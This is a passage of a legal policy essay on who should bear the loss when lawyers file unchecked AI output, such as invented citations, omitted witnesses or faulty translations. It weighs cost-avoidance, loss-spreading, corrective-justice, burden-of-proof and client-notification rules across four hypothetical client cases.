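The client does best in Case A because his appeal is still open. The judges can replace the lawyer without undoing a decision, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Farris*, and a fund would have almost nothing to pay for.

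In Case B, a 40 per cent chance of acquittal can be enough for a new trial under *Strickland*, but it is too low for a malpractice claim. The fund would pay the prisoner 40 per cent of $350,000, but he would still be in prison. The payment is also awkward because a jury would have convicted 60 out of every 100 such prisoners anyway. A legislature might reasonably make the fund wait for the result of a new trial.

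The shop in Case C has lost only money, so a payment could fully replace its loss. Its chance of a repair depends heavily on the court. A New York state appeals court cancelled a default judgment in *Cross v. Lee* on 12 August, according to New York Appellate Digest (2026). The defendants had a real defence and had relied on their lawyer's assurances that he was handling the case. They were also caring for the severely injured infant on whose behalf the lawsuit was brought, which helped explain why they had not pressed him. A shop given similar assurances by its lawyer could make much the same argument in a New York state court. That argument would probably fail in the federal court that decided *Flycatcher*.

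Sanctions can even make the shop worse off. The judge in *Flycatcher* later ordered Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. If a lawyer has no insurance and few savings, paying a sanction leaves less money for the client to collect.

The woman in Case D needs a new hearing before the government deports her. If she is tortured after her return, she has a physical injury, so the rule against claims for purely financial loss would no longer protect the tool maker. But the maker would still blame the lawyer who filed the translation and the people who tortured her.

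Clients may also struggle to prove which tool caused the error. David Stich, a Connecticut lawyer who filed a brief citing three nonexistent cases, blamed the research tool Descrybe.ai. The company replied that its tool can't draft documents and contains no generative AI that could invent a case, according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* (2025).

### Control and the cheapest cost avoider

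One principle places the loss on whoever controlled the error. In Cases A and C this is clearly the lawyer, who could have looked up the citations in minutes. In Case D the lawyer could have paid a human translator to check the statement, and American immigration courts require a translator to certify that a translation is accurate. In Case B the public defender had less control, because the office chose the tool and set the caseload.

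Opponents have some control too. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* warns that lawyers who miss the other side's fake citations lose the chance to recover their fees. That rule is reasonable for lawyers but not for people who represent themselves. Stich's opponent was a pizzeria owner without a lawyer who was trying to undo a default judgment of more than $214,000. The judge found the fake cases herself. She refused to undo the judgment, but she considered Stich's conduct more troubling because the owner had no lawyer.

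The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a related principle in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The loss should therefore fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent that kind of accident at the lowest cost, whether or not it did anything wrong. That party will then take only the precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

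Suppose reading all the police reports in Case B takes eight hours and costs $600. If an AI summary leaves out a decisive witness in one case in 100, and each such error does $140,000 of harm, the average harm is $1,400 per case, so the defender should read the reports. If better tools reduce the rate to one case in 1,000, the average harm falls to $140, and reading everything costs more than it saves. A tool maker that could prevent the remaining omissions for $20 a case would then be the cheapest cost avoider.

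*Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general reason for the maker to bear the loss. A company can change a design once; otherwise every user has to be careful every time. This is a good argument for building a citation check into a legal research tool. It is weaker for a general translation tool, whose maker can't know that one pronoun will decide an asylum case.

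### Spreading the loss

A $200,000 loss could bankrupt the shop in Case C, but a tool maker with 50,000 customers could cover it by charging each of them $4. Insurers and governments can spread losses in the same way. This is a reason to make them pay even if someone else could have prevented the error more cheaply.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* applies this reasoning to physical injuries but not to legal or financial advice. The companies that make and deploy AI would pay for all physical injuries from its use, regardless of fault, through a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. For bad legal or financial advice, Logue would rely on existing law, including a heightened duty of care. Logue's reason is that the remaining risk in financial advice is market risk, which affects many people at once and which insurers can't cover.

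That is a good reason not to make an investment tool's maker pay for a stock market crash. It doesn't apply to Cases B and D, where one summary omitted a neighbour and one translation changed a pronoun. Such errors are mostly independent, and malpractice insurers already cover similar ones. A faulty software update could harm thousands of clients at once, but an insurer could cap what it pays for a single update. Logue is right, though, that nobody should have to guarantee the outcome of a lawsuit.

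Many scholars support liability without fault because they expect victims to find it too hard to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the mainstream theory behind this view is biased towards strict liability for businesses. His doubts may prove influential because he is also leading work on principles of civil liability for AI at the American Law Institute, a private body whose publications courts often follow (Consumer Finance Monitor, *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, 2026). But seeing inside an AI system isn't the main problem for the clients in Cases A and C, since anyone can prove that a cited case doesn't exist.

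### Consent and the duty to repair

A person who knowingly accepts a risk has less reason to complain when it causes a loss. None of the four clients did so. The two defendants couldn't choose their lawyers, the shop chose a lawyer but not a tool, and the asylum seeker couldn't read the English translation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* notes that software makers disclaim liability in long contracts. At most, those contracts show that the lawyer accepted the risk. By contrast, a large company that told its lawyers to use AI and skip the checks to reduce its bill would have accepted the risk itself.

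Another principle, corrective justice, goes back to Aristotle. Under it, people who wrongfully harm others should repair the harm, whether they are rich or poor. Responsibility depends on who did wrong, rather than on who could most cheaply prevent the next error, as in Calabresi's test.

### Where the principles conflict

In Case C, the principles mostly place the loss on the lawyer, who controlled the error, could have avoided it most easily and did wrong, while the shop never accepted the risk. But the lawyer may not have $200,000. Compulsory insurance mostly solves this problem, since the lawyer pays the premiums and the insurer spreads the loss. The supplier did nothing wrong either, so it should recover its wasted costs from the lawyer, but it has no good claim to keep a judgment it might not have won on the merits.

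Case A is also fairly easy. The lawyer should bear the cost of the second brief, and refusing to pay the lawyer for the first roughly achieves that, although the prisoner still bears the delay.

The principles conflict most in Case B. If the defender had tested the tool, read the main witnesses' reports and spot-checked the rest, perhaps nobody would have done wrong, in which case the man would have no claim under corrective justice. But the state funds the defence, influences the caseload and keeps the man in prison, and it can spread the cost of a new trial across all taxpayers. It should therefore bear the risk of the error, even if neither the prosecutor nor the defender was careless.

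In Case D the lawyer should refund the woman's fees and pay for the new translation. The government can also reopen her hearing, which only it has the power to do. One more hearing is a small burden on the government compared with what she may lose.

### Presuming prejudice

Courts could presume prejudice whenever a defence lawyer relied on unchecked AI output. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this rule in print, though several writers have made related arguments about the right to counsel. The Sixth Amendment Center's *A Cronic resolve to America’s chronic right to counsel deficiencies* reads *Cronic* as covering systems so short of training and resources that even a good lawyer couldn't give the prosecution a "fair fight". The defence needs enough resources to do its job, though not necessarily as many as the prosecution has.

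Primus (2020), in *Disaggregating Ineffective Assistance of Counsel Doctrine*, argues that there are four forms of constitutional ineffectiveness and that the *Strickland* test should not govern all of them. Cozier (2026), in *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, similarly complains that courts look at how an individual lawyer performed and overlook what the system allowed the lawyer to do. These arguments would help the man in Case B if his defender had 500 other clients and had been told to rely on summaries, but they wouldn't help a client whose well-paid lawyer was simply lazy.

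A presumption for all unchecked AI output would be too broad. Suppose lawyers relied on unchecked AI summaries in 1,000 cases that ended in conviction, and ten of the summaries left out an important witness. Courts would have to hold up to 1,000 new trials to help ten people. A defendant should at least have to identify something the tool got wrong or left out.

A presumption is much less disruptive before trial, when there is no verdict to undo. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* urges defence lawyers to treat any police report written with AI as unreliable until someone has traced each factual claim to its source. This would put the work on the police, who chose the tool. It wouldn't have helped in Case B, where the police reports were accurate and the error was in the defence's summary.

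### Shifting the burden of proof

American courts have already tried making the state prove that a defence lawyer's error was harmless. In *United States v. Decoster* (1973), a robbery defendant's lawyer had apparently failed to interview witnesses. Judge David Bazelon of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. wrote that once a defendant proved a substantial breach of the lawyer's duties, the government had to show that the breach had caused no prejudice. The court retreated from this rule in 1979, and *Strickland* later put the burden on defendants nationwide.

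The *Decoster* rule would make the most difference in Case B if the neighbour had died before anyone found the omission. Under *Strickland*, the defendant would probably lose because he couldn't show what the neighbour would have said in court. Under *Decoster*, the missing evidence would count against the prosecution instead. O'Connor objected that prosecutors can't supervise defence lawyers, but the defendant had even less chance to prevent the error, and he is the one in prison.

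The best version would be narrow. A defendant would have to show that his lawyer's file contained specific, credible evidence in his favour that the lawyer never looked at. The prosecution would then have to prove that the evidence probably wouldn't have changed the verdict. This would help the man in Case B without giving a new trial to everyone whose lawyer used AI.

In Jenkins v. St. Paul Fire & Marine Insurance Co. (1982), the Louisiana Supreme Court held that if a lawyer's negligence costs a client the chance to bring a claim, the lawyer must prove that the client would have lost anyway. Shifting the burden of proof in this way helps clients when evidence is missing or evenly balanced. It would not help the shop in Case C if the evidence shows that the shop had a 40 per cent chance of winning, because the lawyer could then prove that it would more likely than not have lost. The shop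 would need a court that awards damages for lost chances.

### Telling the client

Lawyers already have a duty to tell current clients about serious mistakes. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) applies this duty to errors that are reasonably likely to harm the client, or that would reasonably make the client consider changing lawyers. The duty would cover the lawyers in Cases A and C. But under the opinion, lawyers have no such duty to former clients, so the defender in Case B could discover the omission a year after the case ended and say nothing. The association should at least extend the duty to former clients who are still in prison.

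The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* covers telling clients that their lawyer uses AI, which is different from telling them about an error. Washington State Bar News' *Fessing Up* (2025) warns lawyers about the risk of not promptly correcting a false citation they discover, but a lawyer could send the judge a corrected brief without telling the client.

Some courts and regulators have ordered lawyers to notify clients as part of a penalty. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Judge Manasco ordered the sanctioned lawyers to send the ruling to their other clients too, a requirement that EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* called unusual. In California, lawyers suspended for 30 days or more may have to notify all their clients, according to Daily Journal's *When AI gets lawyers in trouble*.

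A client who learns of an error only when the court imposes a penalty may learn too late to act. Frank Unstructured's *AI Sanction Cases Archive* (2025) describes a ruling in which the court struck a plaintiff's briefs, ordered the lawyer to give the plaintiff a copy of the ruling, and permanently dismissed the complaint. If the plaintiff first learned of the problem from that ruling, it was too late to hire someone else to fix it.

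Justice Black proposed in *Link* that courts warn clients before dismissing their cases. Courts could also warn clients as soon as a judge orders a lawyer to explain suspicious citations. The clerk should send the notice directly to the client, because a lawyer in trouble has a reason not to pass it on. Stephen Aarons, whose brief in the New Mexico murder appeal contained invented testimony, never told his client that the court had demanded an explanation. In Case C, such a notice might have saved the shop $200,000.

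Notification would help less in Case D, because nobody knows about the error until someone compares the two versions of the statement. The immigration court could tell every applicant, in their own language, that AI may have translated their documents and that they can ask to have the translations checked. If the applicant in Case D later discovers an error, the 90 days should run from the day she discovers it.

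### Keeping penalties off innocent clients

The obvious rule for Case C is that a judge may not end a client's case over false citations unless the client took part in the misconduct or ignored a personal warning. Black's dissent supports this rule, and judges who use the *Poulis* test in some federal courts already consider how far the client was responsible. The law in New York's federal courts is also compatible with it. In *Flycatcher*, Failla cited appeals court decisions that generally require a judge to consider a lesser sanction before dismissing a case. A judge could apply that requirement by first asking whether a new lawyer would solve the problem.

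Some clients might try to gain time by pretending not to know what their lawyers were doing. A direct warning to the client largely prevents this. Judges could still strike a false brief and allow a replacement.

### Making firms and public defender offices pay

Law firms are generally liable to clients for their lawyers' negligence, so a large firm's client doesn't have to rely on one associate's savings for compensation. Responsibility for sanctions is less consistent. ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that, in a trademark case, a senior associate at the firm Buchalter accepted sole responsibility for two hallucinated citations. The judge was satisfied with the steps the firm had taken and imposed no formal sanctions. Such leniency rewards firms for fixing problems, but courts should be careful not to let a firm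 pass the blame to one employee if it provided the tool and set the deadline.

Other proposals would make it harder for a firm to blame the software. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes that some scholars would treat people who use AI agents like employers, who are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) treats doctors, health care organisations and others as a common enterprise to address the problem of dividing responsibility among them. If lawmakers extended this idea to legal AI, the client in Case C could sue the lawyer and the tool maker together and leave them to divide the damages. The proposal is better suited to a specialised product for law firms than to a general chatbot, whose maker has little connection with the lawyer's work.

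A public defender's office can sometimes be liable for its policies even when the individual defender is not. In Miranda v. Clark County (2003), a former death-row prisoner in Nevada alleged that the county defender's office spent little on clients who failed its lie-detector tests and assigned inexperienced lawyers to capital cases without training them. The Ninth Circuit let his claims against the county and the head of the office proceed, because deciding how to spend the office's money is different from defending a client.

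The man in Case B could use *Miranda* if the public defender's office had told its lawyers to rely on untested summaries, but not if his lawyer had ignored a sensible policy. Clark recommends that defence offices adopt written AI policies within a year, which would make it easier to tell these situations apart. Any damages should come from the state's or county's general budget, because taking them from the defender's budget would leave the office less money for its other clients, and more of them would get a lawyer with no time to read the reports.

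### Should AI errors get special rules?

Like a fund only for AI errors, special rules for AI errors would be unfair because they would not help a client whose lawyer had skimmed the reports. Bar authorities also treat human and AI errors alike. D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 388* states that technology hasn't changed lawyers' basic duties, and Daily Journal's *Your new co-counsel* says a lawyer is responsible for false citations whether they came from a junior colleague or an AI tool.

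So the rules on burden of proof, notice and penalties should cover human errors as well. That would cost more, and AI would prompt the reform without being the reason for it. A few differences still justify special rules for AI. A saved AI summary can show exactly what a lawyer saw, so courts could require lawyers to keep it. One fault in a tool can affect many clients, so makers should have to tell law firms about serious faults, much as carmakers announce recalls.

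### Would stricter rules hurt poor clients?

Public defenders have good reasons to want AI. Sixteen of the 17 people interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* were eager to use it to make sense of evidence, and one had a case with more than 100,000 records. The paper cites caseloads of up to 525 misdemeanours per defender in Utah and 1,000 clients in Louisiana. At those caseloads, a 2,000-hour working year allows less than four hours for each Utah case and two hours for each Louisiana client.

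A defender with four hours may have time to read only half of forty police reports. If the neighbour appears in the other half, the client loses the alibi even though no AI was used. An imperfect AI summary of all forty could easily be better than that. If defenders risked personal liability for every omission in a summary, some would stop using AI tools and their clients would be worse off.

But a new trial doesn't cost the defender any money, and neither does a payment from the state. So the objection is a good argument against heavy personal penalties, but only a weak one against helping the client. Higher prices are a more serious worry. One interviewee who takes court-appointed cases couldn't afford Westlaw, so even a small price increase to cover a maker's liability might make a tool unaffordable. The state could pay for the tool, and probably should if it wants defenders to handle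 hundreds of cases.

Another interviewee wanted a rule requiring people to check all AI output, because lawyers short of time would be tempted to trust it. That rule would protect clients only if lawyers had time to follow it. Safer tools can reduce the checking. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a system, developed with New Jersey's public defender, that finds relevant briefs for lawyers to reuse. Lawyers still have to check whether a brief is good, but they know it is real.

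### Finality

Reopening old cases can cause harm. In Case B, the victim might have to testify again after seven years, and the prosecution's witnesses may have died or forgotten what they saw. If the state can't hold a new trial, a guilty man might go free. These harms justify requiring the prisoner to produce specific evidence and to act promptly once he learns about it, but not keeping him in prison when a credible neighbour, whom no jury has heard, says he was at home during the crime.

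Finality matters much less in the other cases. Case A has no decision to protect, and in Case C the judge can require the lawyer to pay for the supplier's delay. In Case D, the government could object that anyone facing deportation might invent a translation error to gain time. But a qualified translator can compare a few disputed sentences with the original in an hour, so the court could quickly reject a false claim and pause the deportation only if the error is real.
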